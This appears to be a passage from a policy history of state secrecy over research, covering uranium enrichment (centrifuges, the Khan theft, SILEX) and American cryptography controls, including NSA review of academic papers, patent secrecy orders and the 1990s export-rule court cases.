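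The secret programme led to at least one other use. In the late 1960s Norman Anderson, a biologist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, worked with Union Carbide's centrifuge engineers on machines to purify viruses. Influenza vaccine at the time consisted mostly of egg debris, which could cause dangerous reactions in people allergic to eggs. In less than a year, they and the drug company Eli Lilly built a production centrifuge that made the vaccine far purer. Waters says, without giving a source, that such vaccines have saved hundreds of thousands of lives. Secrecy did not prevent this benefit, but Anderson worked at a nuclear laboratory, close to the engineers, and a biologist at an ordinary university would have had a harder time learning what they could build.

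### The Khan theft and the spread of centrifuges

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands later combined their efforts in a company called Urenco. In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole centrifuge blueprints from its Dutch operation. Pakistan used them to build a secret enrichment plant at Kahuta, and Khan's network later passed the technology to Iran and North Korea.

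The agreement may still have had an effect in the roughly 15 years before the theft. A rough estimate by Union Carbide in 1964 suggests that secrecy could delay a centrifuge program by two or three years. The company calculated that an advanced industrial country would need eight years to build a small centrifuge plant for weapons, or five if it had some knowledge of American developments. A moderately industrial country would need about nine years, or seven with such knowledge. Union Carbide put Pakistan in a third group, which it thought could not develop centrifuges without foreign help.

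These were a contractor's forecasts, and the company had been more pessimistic in 1960, when it estimated that the most advanced countries would need only five years. Khan's theft of Urenco's designs is better evidence that the secrets had value, because Zippe's reports had been public since about 1959.

Kemp, by contrast, argues that nearly any state can build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that export controls could stop. His evidence is the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries. He also thinks Iran would have done better with a simpler machine than with the advanced Dutch designs it got from Khan. If he is right, the 1960 agreement protected improvements that a country seeking a few bombs did not need.

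Kemp makes a strong case that secrecy could not keep centrifuges from a determined country forever. The agreement could still have delayed some countries, and a few years can matter if a government changes its mind or its rivals find out. Plans alone were not enough to build a plant, so Khan and his associates also had to buy specialised equipment through secret networks. The National Security Archive calls the American effort to stop Pakistan "half-hearted", because Washington had other Cold War priorities. Firmer action against those purchases might have delayed Pakistan more than better protection of the blueprints. Few countries were trying to build centrifuge plants in the 1960s, so the slow spread of the technology before Khan is only weak evidence that secrecy worked.

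### Why the American centrifuge stalled

In 1977 President Carter decided to build a large centrifuge plant at Piketon, Ohio. The government cancelled it on 5 June 1985, after spending more than $3 billion on developing and deploying the technology. This was the biggest setback to American centrifuges, and it had little to do with secrecy. Demand for enriched uranium was falling, the world had too many enrichment plants, and officials hoped a new laser process would be cheaper.

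Urenco succeeded with centrifuges even though its founders had accepted the same secrecy in 1960, so secrecy cannot easily explain why the Europeans built a centrifuge industry while the Americans cancelled theirs. West Germany and the Netherlands had more reason to persist with centrifuges because they had no large diffusion plants. Today all commercial enrichment plants use centrifuges, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026).

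The laser process that helped end the Piketon project did not succeed either. The government funded it until the late 1990s. USEC, the American enrichment company Waters worked for, suspended it in 1999 after deciding it could not compete.

### SILEX and the law on private research

The American government left research on new methods of isotope separation, including laser separation, unclassified until officials judged that a method had a "reasonable potential" for producing practical quantities of nuclear material. *Uranium Laser Isotope Separation and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, a 1970s paper from the Energy Research and Development Administration, sets out this policy. A 1972 notice told "any person" working on isotope separation to inform the Atomic Energy Commission once a process had been demonstrated.

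The policy left early research unrestricted, which was better than classifying everything. But a university group could lose the right to publish just as its method began to work, and it could not predict when that would happen. Reagan's 1985 directive later required agencies to decide whether to classify research before awarding a grant, but it did not override the Atomic Energy Act.

Government and commercial secrecy both limited what outsiders could learn about laser enrichment. *Laser enrichment process called proliferation resistant* (Physics Today, 1979) reported that detailed information on laser separation had always been hard to get. Some of it was classified, but companies were also keeping their own work confidential, and declassification would not have released that work.

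In the 1990s an Australian company, Silex Systems, developed a laser process called SILEX, short for separation of isotopes by laser excitation. USEC acquired an interest in it. On 26 June 2001 the US Department of Energy announced that it had classified "certain privately generated information" about the process as Restricted Data. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) explains that the department did so because the process could help make uranium for weapons as well as for power plants. The existence of the process remained public.

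The department relied on the Atomic Energy Act because the executive order on classification does not cover private information. In 1998, after critics objected to the idea of secret private research, the department had adopted a rule that only the Energy Secretary or the deputy secretary could classify private information, and that they had to do so in writing and give public notice. SILEX was the first case under the rule.

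American law alone could not bind a laboratory in Sydney, but Australia and the United States signed a cooperation agreement in May 2000 and both classified the technology in June 2001, according to *SILEX Uranium Enrichment Technology*, a summary from the company's side. The owners had good reason to cooperate because they hoped to use the process commercially in the United States. They did not contest the decision, so no court had to consider whether it was constitutional.

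SILEX was an unusual but not unique case of the government classifying a private invention under the Act. Secrecy News at one point called it the only one, then printed a correction. Energy Department officials remembered at least one other laser separation process, and a former official thought that some of KMS Fusion's laser fusion work had also been classified this way. One official described "a long history" of the department approaching private researchers whose work it thought it should review.

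### The market for laser enrichment

Global Laser Enrichment, a company led by General Electric and Hitachi, obtained exclusive rights to develop SILEX under a 2006 agreement. In 2012 it completed a test and received an American licence to build a full-scale plant in Wilmington, North Carolina. The Federation of American Scientists and other groups, without access to the classified details, had argued against the process because they thought it could make the spread of nuclear weapons more likely.

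The plant never went ahead. In July 2014 the company cut its spending and stopped related work in Australia because of "current adverse market conditions", as *GLE consolidates laser uranium separation as market bites* (2014) reported. Japan had shut down its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident, which reduced demand for fuel. General Electric and Hitachi said in 2016 that they wanted to leave the venture, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Global Laser Enrichment Facility Licensing* attributes to changed business priorities and the difficult market. In 2018 Silex abandoned an attempt to buy control because it considered the business too risky, according to World Nuclear News. Silex did take a majority stake in January 2021, and the venture gave up the Wilmington licence as part of the change in ownership.

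Classification may have made SILEX more expensive to develop and harder for investors to assess. But the process was already classified when General Electric and Hitachi invested, so secrecy alone is a poor explanation for their withdrawal ten years later. The companies blamed the market, though they might not have wanted to criticise the governments whose approval they needed.

Demand has since recovered, partly because the United States is ending imports of Russian uranium. On 30 November 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a SILEX plant at Paducah, Kentucky, that would recover usable uranium from waste left by decades of gaseous diffusion. At full capacity it could supply the equivalent of 47 per cent of the enrichment that American reactor operators bought in 2025, according to *NRC Licenses First New Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Nearly 15 Years* (Mercer, 2026). Global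 Laser Enrichment hopes to start commercial production in 2030 but has not made a final decision to invest in the plant, which would cost about $1.76 billion.

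## Cryptography research and the National Security Agency, 1975 to 1989

Inventing a cipher takes little more than mathematics, whereas enriching uranium takes ore, machines and a site. A government that wants to stop people from inventing ciphers therefore has to control information. No American law made cryptography born secret. Before the 1970s the government hardly needed such a law, since most of the advanced work took place under its own control, mainly at the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and breaks other countries' codes.

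### A cipher with a public key

A cipher scrambles a message according to a key, usually a long number. In the ciphers people used before 1976, the sender and receiver shared one key, so they had to agree on it privately beforehand, for example by sending a courier. In November 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published "New Directions in Cryptography", which proposed giving each person two keys. Anyone could use a person's public key to scramble a message, but only that person would have the private key to unscramble it, so two strangers could write to each other in secret without first agreeing on a key.

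In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT devised RSA, the first complete public system of this kind. It relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is very slow. The method also works with small numbers, and Landau sets it out in full in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*.

Suppose a bank picks the primes 3 and 11. It publishes their product, 33, and tells customers to cube their messages. To find the number it will use for decoding, the bank subtracts one from each prime and multiplies the results to get 20. It then looks for a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 20, and finds 7. To send the message 4, a customer cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The bank raises 31 to the power 7 and divides by 33, which leaves the original message,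 4, as the remainder. An eavesdropper who could split 33 into 3 and 11 could find the 7 too. Splitting 33 is easy, but nobody has a practical way to split the product of two primes that are each hundreds of digits long.

The bank can also use its private number to sign a message. It raises 4 to the power 7, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 16. Anyone can cube 16, divide by 33 and get back 4 as the remainder, which shows that the sender knew the private number.

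Public-key cryptography alarmed the NSA for two reasons. According to a declassified NSA history, it freed users from having to exchange keys regularly, and officials feared that other countries, especially in the Third World, would buy more secure equipment. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) found in another internal history that the agency also considered the technique already classified. The agency accepted, however, that Diffie and Hellman had worked without access to secrets.

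### The letter to the engineers

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers. He warned that federal arms export rules covered encryption, and that the institute and its authors might face prosecution for publishing or presenting such work without government approval. The institute was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University that included papers by Hellman's group. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters soon discovered that he worked for the NSA.

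Hellman had earlier asked the agency which topics to avoid, and it had refused to tell him. He now consulted Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, who found that neither the executive order on classification nor the Atomic Energy Act prevented the publication of unclassified research on codes. The law on arms exports was a possible threat, but Schwartz concluded that the group could legally publish. Hellman recalled Schwartz adding that Stanford could not pay his fine or go to jail for him if a court found him guilty.

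Schwartz advised against letting two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, present their own papers, because the university might find it harder to justify paying their legal bills. The students wanted to present anyway, but changed their minds after talking to their families. On 10 October Hellman gave their talks while they stood on stage with him, and the government took no action.

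The letter had no legal force, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own. The NSA history also says this, but adds that he had been promoting the same idea inside the agency, which "hunted diligently for a way to stop cryptography from going public". According to *Regulating Contested Reality* in Technology's Stories, the Justice Department had decided by 1980 that applying the arms rules to publications was unconstitutional. The letter also failed to stop the research from spreading. *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, and 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report.

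### Grants from the National Science Foundation

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research at universities, had paid for some of this work. In 1975 one of its grantees asked whether the NSA had sole authority to fund cryptography. According to Wallerstein (1982), *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, an appendix to the Corson panel's report, the foundation's lawyers found no basis for such authority.

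Banisar (1999) reports in *Stopping Science* that in 1977 the NSA told a foundation official that federal law gave it complete control over cryptography, but backed off when he challenged the claim. The foundation agreed to send the agency research proposals for technical comment, but said it would not accept unexplained objections.

The reviewers missed the importance of the most significant proposal, Rivest's application for the funding that supported RSA. They had seen it, but its wording was so general that they "did not spot the threat", according to the NSA history. Reviewers can hardly identify a discovery from a proposal written before the applicant has made it.

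In the summer of 1980 the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, wrote to the National Science Foundation about new proposals from Adleman and Rivest. He said publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and suggested both men seek NSA funding instead. Adleman protested because he feared his work would be classified. The White House eventually decided that both agencies would keep funding cryptography, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996).

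The foundation approved Adleman's grant in December 1980. The grant required him to report any result that might need classification and to delay publishing it for up to 60 days while officials checked. MIT objected to this wording. Rivest got his grant only in September 1981, about 13 months after Inman's letter, once the university and the foundation had agreed on different terms.

The NSA also started its own programme of unclassified grants, and Hellman was one of the first applicants. Inman persuaded the Office of Naval Research, which had helped to fund RSA, to coordinate its cryptography grants with the agency. These arrangements may have influenced research more than the public disputes did. Corrigan-Gibbs notes that funders often do not have to explain why they reject a proposal, so outsiders cannot tell how much influence the agency had.

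### The secrecy orders of 1978

In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist there. About six months later, at the NSA's request, the patent office sent him a secrecy order that forbade him to describe the device to anyone except federal agents. The office did not say why it had issued the order, how long it would last or how to appeal. Davida protested, his chancellor appealed to the NSF, and newspapers took up the story. The government withdrew the order in June 1978.

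Carl Nicolai and two other engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a simple voice scrambler that they planned to sell for $100. The government lifted the order that October. According to Banisar, the NSA called both orders mistakes.

Publicity probably ended the orders faster than a formal appeal would have. The orders delayed two inventions by months but could not slow the field much, because academics could publish without applying for a patent. They also made Davida a determined opponent of every later compromise.

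### Inman's case for restraint

Inman became director in July 1977, at almost the same time Meyer sent his letter, and asked senior officials for options. Some wanted to do nothing, because a public argument might prompt other countries to buy better cipher machines. Inman first tried legislation. His lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict the spread of sensitive cryptographic material for up to five years, with prison terms of five years for violations. Neither Congress nor the Carter administration wanted to give the Pentagon more control over commerce or universities, and the bill did not become law.

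In January 1979 Inman gave the first public speech by an NSA director. He said that some people worried that the government had too much power over private cryptography, but "my concern is that the government has too little".

The argument for restraint was serious. Reading another country's messages depends on that country not knowing that its cipher is weak. If a professor publishes a way to break that type of cipher, the country can replace it, and the United States may lose a source of intelligence it cannot easily regain. Publishing a good cipher can do the same damage, because any government can adopt it.

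Publication could also endanger American codes. In 1982 the agency was designing equipment to last until 2030, and some machines still in use dated from shortly after the Second World War. A new result could shorten the life of thousands of machines. The agency could not prove its case in public without revealing which codes it could read. Inman could say only that the NSA would not stay in the business if it did not "occasionally enjoy some cryptanalytic successes".

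Hellman accepted part of this argument. In his 1977 memo to Schwartz, he wrote that secret cryptography had been enormously useful to the Allies in the Second World War. But businesses were now moving their records and payments onto computers, and he thought weak commercial ciphers would themselves threaten national security. The NSA had evidence for this view, since it had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was collecting large amounts of information from the telephone calls of the American government and defence companies. Inman made a strong case about the intelligence the country might lose, but he gave too little weight to what good public ciphers could protect.

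### Voluntary review

Inman also talked to his critics. At Berkeley he spent an hour in what he called "a dialogue of the deaf", until a university official asked the faculty to suppose that Inman was telling the truth. They began to discuss compromises and suggested finding an honest broker. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, agreed to sponsor the talks. In 1980 it formed the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included the NSA's general counsel.

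The group considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. In 1981 it recommended a voluntary trial. Authors would send their papers to the NSA at the same time as to a journal, and the agency would reply promptly with any changes it wanted and, as far as possible, its reasons. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, but authors and journals could ignore the result.

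Hellman supported the plan, and Davida wrote the only dissent. He argued that nobody could easily separate basic research from knowledge useful in real systems, and that voluntary review might lead to compulsory review. The NSA was also dissatisfied, because it worried that a "blockbuster" paper, one with a radical breakthrough, might slip through while a journal was already considering it. Diffie and Landau write in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2005) that the agency had hoped for legal restraints on publication and later got better results from licensing the export of products.

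The reviewers asked for very few changes. Wallerstein counted about 46 papers by 1982, while Landau gives 35. Both report that the agency raised concerns about only two, and Wallerstein adds that everyone was satisfied with how these were resolved. By January 1988 authors had submitted more than 500 papers. The agency no longer gave exact figures but said it had asked for changes in "a small number". At least one researcher withheld work from publication at the NSA's request.

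That one paper could have mattered more than all the minor edits, but outsiders cannot judge its value. Some computer scientists also told Landau that even voluntary submission had a chilling effect. In 1996, however, the National Research Council found no apparent long-term chilling effect on academic research.

The review system depended on a small field and a reviewer that understood it. Wallerstein estimated that the field in 1982 had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. Inman recalled that review lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. The system still existed formally in 1996, but by 1999, according to Banisar, almost nobody without ties to the NSA submitted papers for review.

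### The secrecy order of 1987

The last major dispute of the period concerned a way to prove one's identity without revealing a password. Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Shamir, all at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, developed it from a recent idea called a zero-knowledge proof.

A simplified version uses 33 again. A card holder has a secret number, 7. She squares it to get 49, divides by 33 and publishes the remainder, 16. To prove that she knows the secret, she picks a random number, such as 5, and sends the checker its square, 25. The checker then asks for either the random number or the random number multiplied by the secret. In the first case she sends 5, and the checker confirms that its square is 25. In the second she multiplies 5 by 7 to get 35, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 2. The checker squares it to get 4, and confirms that 25 times 16, which is 400, also leaves a remainder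 of 4 when divided by 33.

Someone who does not know the secret can prepare for only one of the two questions, so he has an even chance of getting caught in each round. His chance of passing 20 rounds is about one in a million. The random number hides the secret, so the checker learns nothing that would help him impersonate the card holder. With realistic numbers, the full scheme was about 100 times faster than schemes based on RSA.

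The three inventors applied for an American patent on 9 July 1986. On 6 January 1987, three days before the deadline, the patent office issued a secrecy order at the US Army's request. The inventors had to warn every American they had told about the work and give the government the name of every foreigner they had told. By then they had lectured on it in Israel, Europe and the United States, including at two large conferences in California.

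They had also submitted a paper to a computer science conference in New York, and Shamir had to tell its organisers to destroy their copies. Scientists at Bell Labs and a *New York Times* reporter telephoned the NSA, and within two days the government cancelled the order, officially because the inventors were not Americans. It told Shamir about a month and a half later, just before the paper was due out. The order therefore lasted about three months at most.

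Landau suspected that the NSA had stepped in to help, but the agency would not comment at the time. The later NSA history confirms that the agency helped lift a secrecy order on a patent application by Shamir. The agency's experts knew the work was already public, but the army's reviewers apparently did not. Landau also points out that the NSA had reason to stay on good terms with academics, since they were sending it their papers. Shamir gave his talk in May to about 300 people and thanked the agency for its help. Feige, Fiat and Shamir (1988) published the full paper, *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Identity*, in the first volume of the *Journal of Cryptology*.

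### Growth of the field and the agency's fears

Figures for the field's growth are incomplete. If the field really was producing fewer than 100 papers a year in 1982, the 500 submissions to voluntary review by early 1988 suggest that many authors took part and that the field was probably growing. It had its own conferences and at least two specialist journals. The controls clearly did not stop open cryptography research, though it might have grown faster without them.

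The NSA's fears mostly did not come true in this period. Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that other countries adopted the new ciphers much more slowly than he had expected, so the damage to intelligence was smaller than he had feared. He said good encryption was available outside governments, but there was no demand for it there. He also said that if he had to decide again, he would ask how quickly researchers could make good ciphers available to protect companies as well as the government.

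An internal NSA debate about cipher machines supports the same conclusion. The second volume (1981) of a secret lecture series for NSA staff that began with Boak (1973) records an argument that the agency had never seen a foreign country use an American cipher design, although it had lost several. Other officials answered that foreigners might still copy individual techniques. Inman and the lecturer had access to secret evidence, but outsiders cannot check their claims.

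### Secret discoveries in Britain and at IBM

Government mathematicians in Britain had found public-key cryptography first. James Ellis, of the codebreaking agency GCHQ, proposed the idea in a secret paper in 1970. His colleague Clifford Cocks found essentially the RSA method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found a method like Diffie and Hellman's in 1974. The British government revealed this only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

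The three men lost most of the credit because their work was secret, but American academics soon found the same methods, so the secrecy delayed everyone else by only a few years. GCHQ seems to have made little practical use of the discovery in the 1970s. Secrecy was probably not the only reason, since computers were slow and a government could already send keys by courier. The NSA later used RSA's technique in its secure telephones.

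Open researchers quickly saw that public keys could be used to sign messages, which the British group apparently had not considered. Aaronson points out in *What does the NSA think of academic cryptographers* that academics who developed zero-knowledge proofs and related ideas later won three Turing Awards, computing's highest prize, although their work was of no immediate interest to the NSA. An agency that wanted to protect and read government messages had little reason to pursue these ideas, so they might have come much later if public-key cryptography had stayed secret.

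IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in the mid-1970s. The US government adopted it in 1977 for unclassified data, and banks used it widely. IBM's designers already knew about differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the results differ. Differences that appear more often than chance would predict reveal parts of the key. IBM made DES resistant to this attack and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the method secret. Two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published it around 1990, and in 1994 an IBM designer disclosed that the company had known about it since 1974.

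Secrecy had a plausible benefit in this case. American users got a cipher that resisted the attack, and the NSA may have been able to use the method against foreign ciphers for about 16 years. But other designers did not know about the attack, so they could not protect their ciphers from it. Biham and Shamir used it to break FEAL, a Japanese cipher published in 1987.

Secrecy also made academics distrust DES. The NSA had helped to strengthen the cipher's substitution tables, which replace one group of digits with another, but academics suspected it of hiding a weakness in them. They were right that the agency had weakened the cipher in another way, by pressing IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48. The NSA and IBM settled on 56 bits, which left an attacker with 256 times fewer keys to try than with 64. Inman had publicly called the charge of tampering "totally false".

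Outsiders still cannot tell how many other results the NSA discovered first. Schneier (2025) reported in *The NSA's "Fifty Years of Mathematical Cryptanalysis (1937–1987)"* that the agency had released another copy of its history of codebreaking mathematics from 1937 to 1987 that year, but that many passages were still blacked out.

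## Encryption export rules, 1992 to 2000

By the late 1980s American academics could publish papers on cryptography, but they usually needed a licence to send a working program abroad, even if it used a published method. The Arms Export Control Act lets the president decide which goods count as munitions. The State Department's munitions list covered tanks, body armour and any "software with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality". The department relied almost entirely on the NSA to decide which encryption products needed a licence, according to Altman and McGlone's *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls* (1996). American law did not limit encryption at home, so export licences were the NSA's only effective way to influence which ciphers foreigners used.

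Until 1983 every export of cryptography needed its own licence. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes how the government then relaxed the rules in steps. Products that only checked a user's identity or detected tampering moved to the Commerce Department, which controlled goods with both civilian and military uses and had to decide on licences within 120 days. Banks could get strong encryption for moving money. Most software that kept messages secret was still classed as a munition. The State Department had no deadline for deciding on licences for munitions, and it did not have to consider whether foreign companies already sold equivalent products.

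### Key lengths

In 1992 the government and the Software Publishers Association, an industry group, agreed on a shortcut for moving mass-market software to the Commerce Department's list. A program qualified if it used one of two approved ciphers with a 40-bit key. A bit is a 0 or a 1, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. An attacker who knows the cipher can try keys one by one until the message makes sense.

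A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. In January 1996 an MIT undergraduate found a 40-bit key in eight days with a single $83,000 graphics computer, which tested about 830,000 keys a second. Trying every key at that speed would take about 15 days, but on average an attacker finds the key halfway through. A year later someone broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001).

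A 128-bit key has 88 more bits than a 40-bit key, so it has 2^88, or about 3 × 10^26, times as many possible values. The student's computer would have needed about 10^25 years to try them all. A billion computers, each a billion times faster, would still need about 13 million years. An attacker could not succeed by trying keys, but might find a flaw in the cipher or the program.

The 1992 conditions also capped the public keys in these programs at 512 bits. A 512-bit RSA key is weaker than a 128-bit symmetric key because an attacker can break it by splitting one number into its two prime factors, and known methods do this far faster than trying every possible key. An academic team factored a 512-bit number in 1999.

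The National Research Council's committee found no technical analysis behind the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. In December 1996 the Clinton administration moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department and raised the limit to 56 bits. To qualify, companies had to show they were working on "key recovery", in which a third party keeps a spare key that the authorities can obtain. Searching for a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long as searching for a 40-bit key, but volunteers broke a 56-bit key in 1997.

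### Karn's book and disk

Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* included source code for several ciphers. In February 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer in California, asked the State Department whether he could export the book, and the department said within three weeks that he could. Karn then asked about a disk containing the same source code, and the department replied that the disk was a "defense article". He appealed twice, and in June 1995 the department upheld its decision.

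The difference came from how the regulations classified software. They exempted published information, but only if it was "technical data", such as a written description of a cipher. The government treated a program on a disk as a product, so publishing it did not free it from control. Officials also argued that someone who types in hundreds of lines of code from a book has to do extra work and may make mistakes, and that export controls work by adding up such obstacles. Academic cryptographers were scornful, and one asked whether officials thought "that terrorists can't type".

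Having to scan source code from paper was a small obstacle to exporting software. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed source code of PGP, a popular program for encrypting email, and turned it back into working software. By then the government had reserved the right to control printed code that was easy to scan. PGP's author, Philip Zimmermann, had spent about three years under criminal investigation because someone had posted an earlier version on the internet. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. The National Research Council's committee thought that a couple of copies abroad would have been harmless, and that officials' real concern was that PGP might gain millions of users.

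Karn sued, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against him in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). Judge Charles Richey held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the government listed as a defence article. He assumed without deciding that the First Amendment protected the code, but found that the government restricted the disk because it would help foreigners hide messages, not because of any idea it expressed. The restriction therefore needed only to serve an important purpose and be no broader than necessary.

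Karn objected that foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet. Richey refused to weigh this objection because he considered it a foreign policy judgement for the president. He also held that it was rational to treat the book and the disk differently, since Karn had conceded that the printed code took more time and effort to use. The government changed the rules while Karn's appeal was pending, and in 1997 the appeals court sent the case back without deciding whether Richey was right.

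### Bernstein's cipher

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein designed a cipher called Snuffle. He built it from a hash function, a formula that turns a message into a short fingerprint, which programmers use to detect tampering. The government let companies export products that only detected tampering fairly freely, and Bernstein had shown how to turn such a tool into a cipher. He wanted to publish a paper with the mathematics, two short programs and a set of instructions in English. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to export any of these, including the paper. After a long and fruitless correspondence about what the rules covered, he sued in February 1995.

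Judge Marilyn Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Bernstein three times. In April 1996 she found that source code was speech. That December, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), she held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint on speech. The Commerce Department then took over licensing with similar rules, and in August 1997 she struck those down too, partly because they treated encryption more harshly than other software. That order did not take effect while the government appealed.

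On 6 May 1999, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, a Ninth Circuit panel upheld the district court's decision by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations. Source code states a method exactly, and colleagues can turn it into a running program and test it. She objected most to the licensing procedure, which let officials refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but no time limit applied if they referred the application to the president, and no court could review a refusal.

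The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer directly. Fletcher answered that a computer cannot run source code until another program translates it, and that speech does not lose its protection just because it also does something useful. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that Bernstein used code to express ideas, but thought that nearly everyone else wanted encryption code in order to encrypt things. In his view, Bernstein could challenge how the rules applied to him, but could not have them struck down for everyone.

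Nelson was probably right about how most people use such code, but that did not address the majority's objection that the licensing system had no firm deadline and no court review. The majority did not hold that all software was speech, and a licensing system with clear criteria, short deadlines and quick court review might have survived.

The government asked for a rehearing of the decision in June, according to the Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999). On 30 September the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the May opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The opinion is therefore not binding precedent, though people still cite it as having established that code is speech.

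The rehearing never took place. The government changed the rules again, and in April 2000 the appeals court sent the case back to Patel's court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but no court struck them down.

### Junger's course

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. He had written some encryption programs to show students how computers work, and he wanted to post them on his website. The rules counted posting such a program online as an export unless the author blocked foreign readers. In 1997 he asked the Commerce Department about five programs and a chapter of his textbook. The department said that four of the programs needed a licence. It allowed him to export the chapter on paper, but said he might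 need a licence to export an electronic version, since the chapter contained code.

Junger sued instead of applying for a licence, and in 1998 a district judge ruled against him on the grounds that encryption code was mainly functional. On 4 April 2000 three Sixth Circuit appeal judges unanimously reversed that ruling in *Junger v. Daley*. They held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. They added that national security can outweigh free speech, and that a court should consider what the code can do when weighing the two. Because the rules had just changed, they sent the case back to the lower court without weighing the two themselves.

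*Junger* is the only one of the three cases with a standing appeals court ruling that source code is protected speech. The appeals court did not decide whether the export rules were constitutional, and the Supreme Court never ruled on any of the three cases.

### Harm to research

The rules did little to stop cryptographers from publishing papers. In a 1980 newsletter, the State Department had said that its rules on technical data did not cover basic theoretical research or require anyone to submit papers for review. But it also said that the rules covered algorithms with an "advanced cryptologic application", and that speakers needed approval before disclosing such material to foreigners at a conference. This distinction was hard to apply because a good paper on ciphers often contains a usable algorithm.

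The National Research Council's committee found that academics were often unsure whether the export rules allowed them to discuss cryptography with a foreigner in the room or teach it to foreign graduate students. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, Junger worried that he might not be able to accept foreign students in his class. The committee also found that the government generally did not enforce these rules. Nobody seems to have documented a case in which a university turned away a foreign student because of them, so the evidence shows confusion and worry more than lost training.

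Fletcher wrote in her opinion that there was "ample evidence" of cryptographers censoring themselves, and concluded that the rules had chilled scientific expression. But the example she quoted, from the National Research Council, was about companies that avoided criticising the licensing system for fear of losing future licences. It did not show that scientists withheld results. Bernstein's case is better evidence, because he asked for permission and spent years on letters and litigation over a short program.

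The rules had a clearer effect on software that researchers shared. Kerberos, which MIT developed, uses cryptography to let a computer network check who its users are. The government did not mean to restrict this use, but Kerberos could also encrypt messages with the same cipher, so most sites that distributed it removed the cipher and all the code that called it. Foreign users then had to repair the program before it could check anyone's identity. This was an unintended effect of the rules, although the distributors may have been overcautious. The committee knew of nobody who had asked the government whether a version that only checked identities would be exempt.

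Some free software projects kept their encryption work outside the United States. OpenBSD, an operating system run from Canada, relied on programmers in other countries for its encryption. The developers of FreeS/WAN, a project to encrypt internet traffic on computers running Linux, refused even small corrections from Americans because they feared that these would bring the whole program under American law. The main developers of Linux left strong encryption out of the standard version, and programmers abroad distributed it separately.

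These fears had some basis. A large American bank told the committee that one US citizen working on its software in England might "taint" it and put it under American controls. Users everywhere could still get the free programs, so the rules mainly hurt Americans who wanted to contribute and projects that went without their help. Nobody has measured how much worse the software was as a result.

### Harm to industry

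The rules affected companies more than universities, because companies sold finished programs and made about half of their sales abroad. Writing a second version with a shorter key cost little, but marketing and supporting two versions cost much more. Companies therefore often sold the weaker version everywhere, even though the rules did not apply to domestic sales. Netscape sold a browser with 128-bit keys in American shops, but far more Americans used the downloadable version, which had 40-bit keys. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4.0 worldwide with 40-bit encryption, which American customers could replace but often did not.

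Small companies without export lawyers had a harder time, and some left out encryption altogether. The rules also put companies' own secrets at risk. A multinational told the committee that intruders had broken into its office in China and apparently copied computer files. File encryption would have reduced the damage, but the export rules had made it hard for the company to install it there.

The financial cost is very uncertain. The National Research Council's committee could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. It put the minimum at a few hundred million dollars a year and expected this to grow. A trade association cited a survey that found $160 million in known losses in 1993. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a research group in Washington, predicted that the policy would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion by 2002,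 but the government relaxed the rules before then. The forecast also included slower growth in other industries and missed savings for businesses, which nobody could have checked afterwards.

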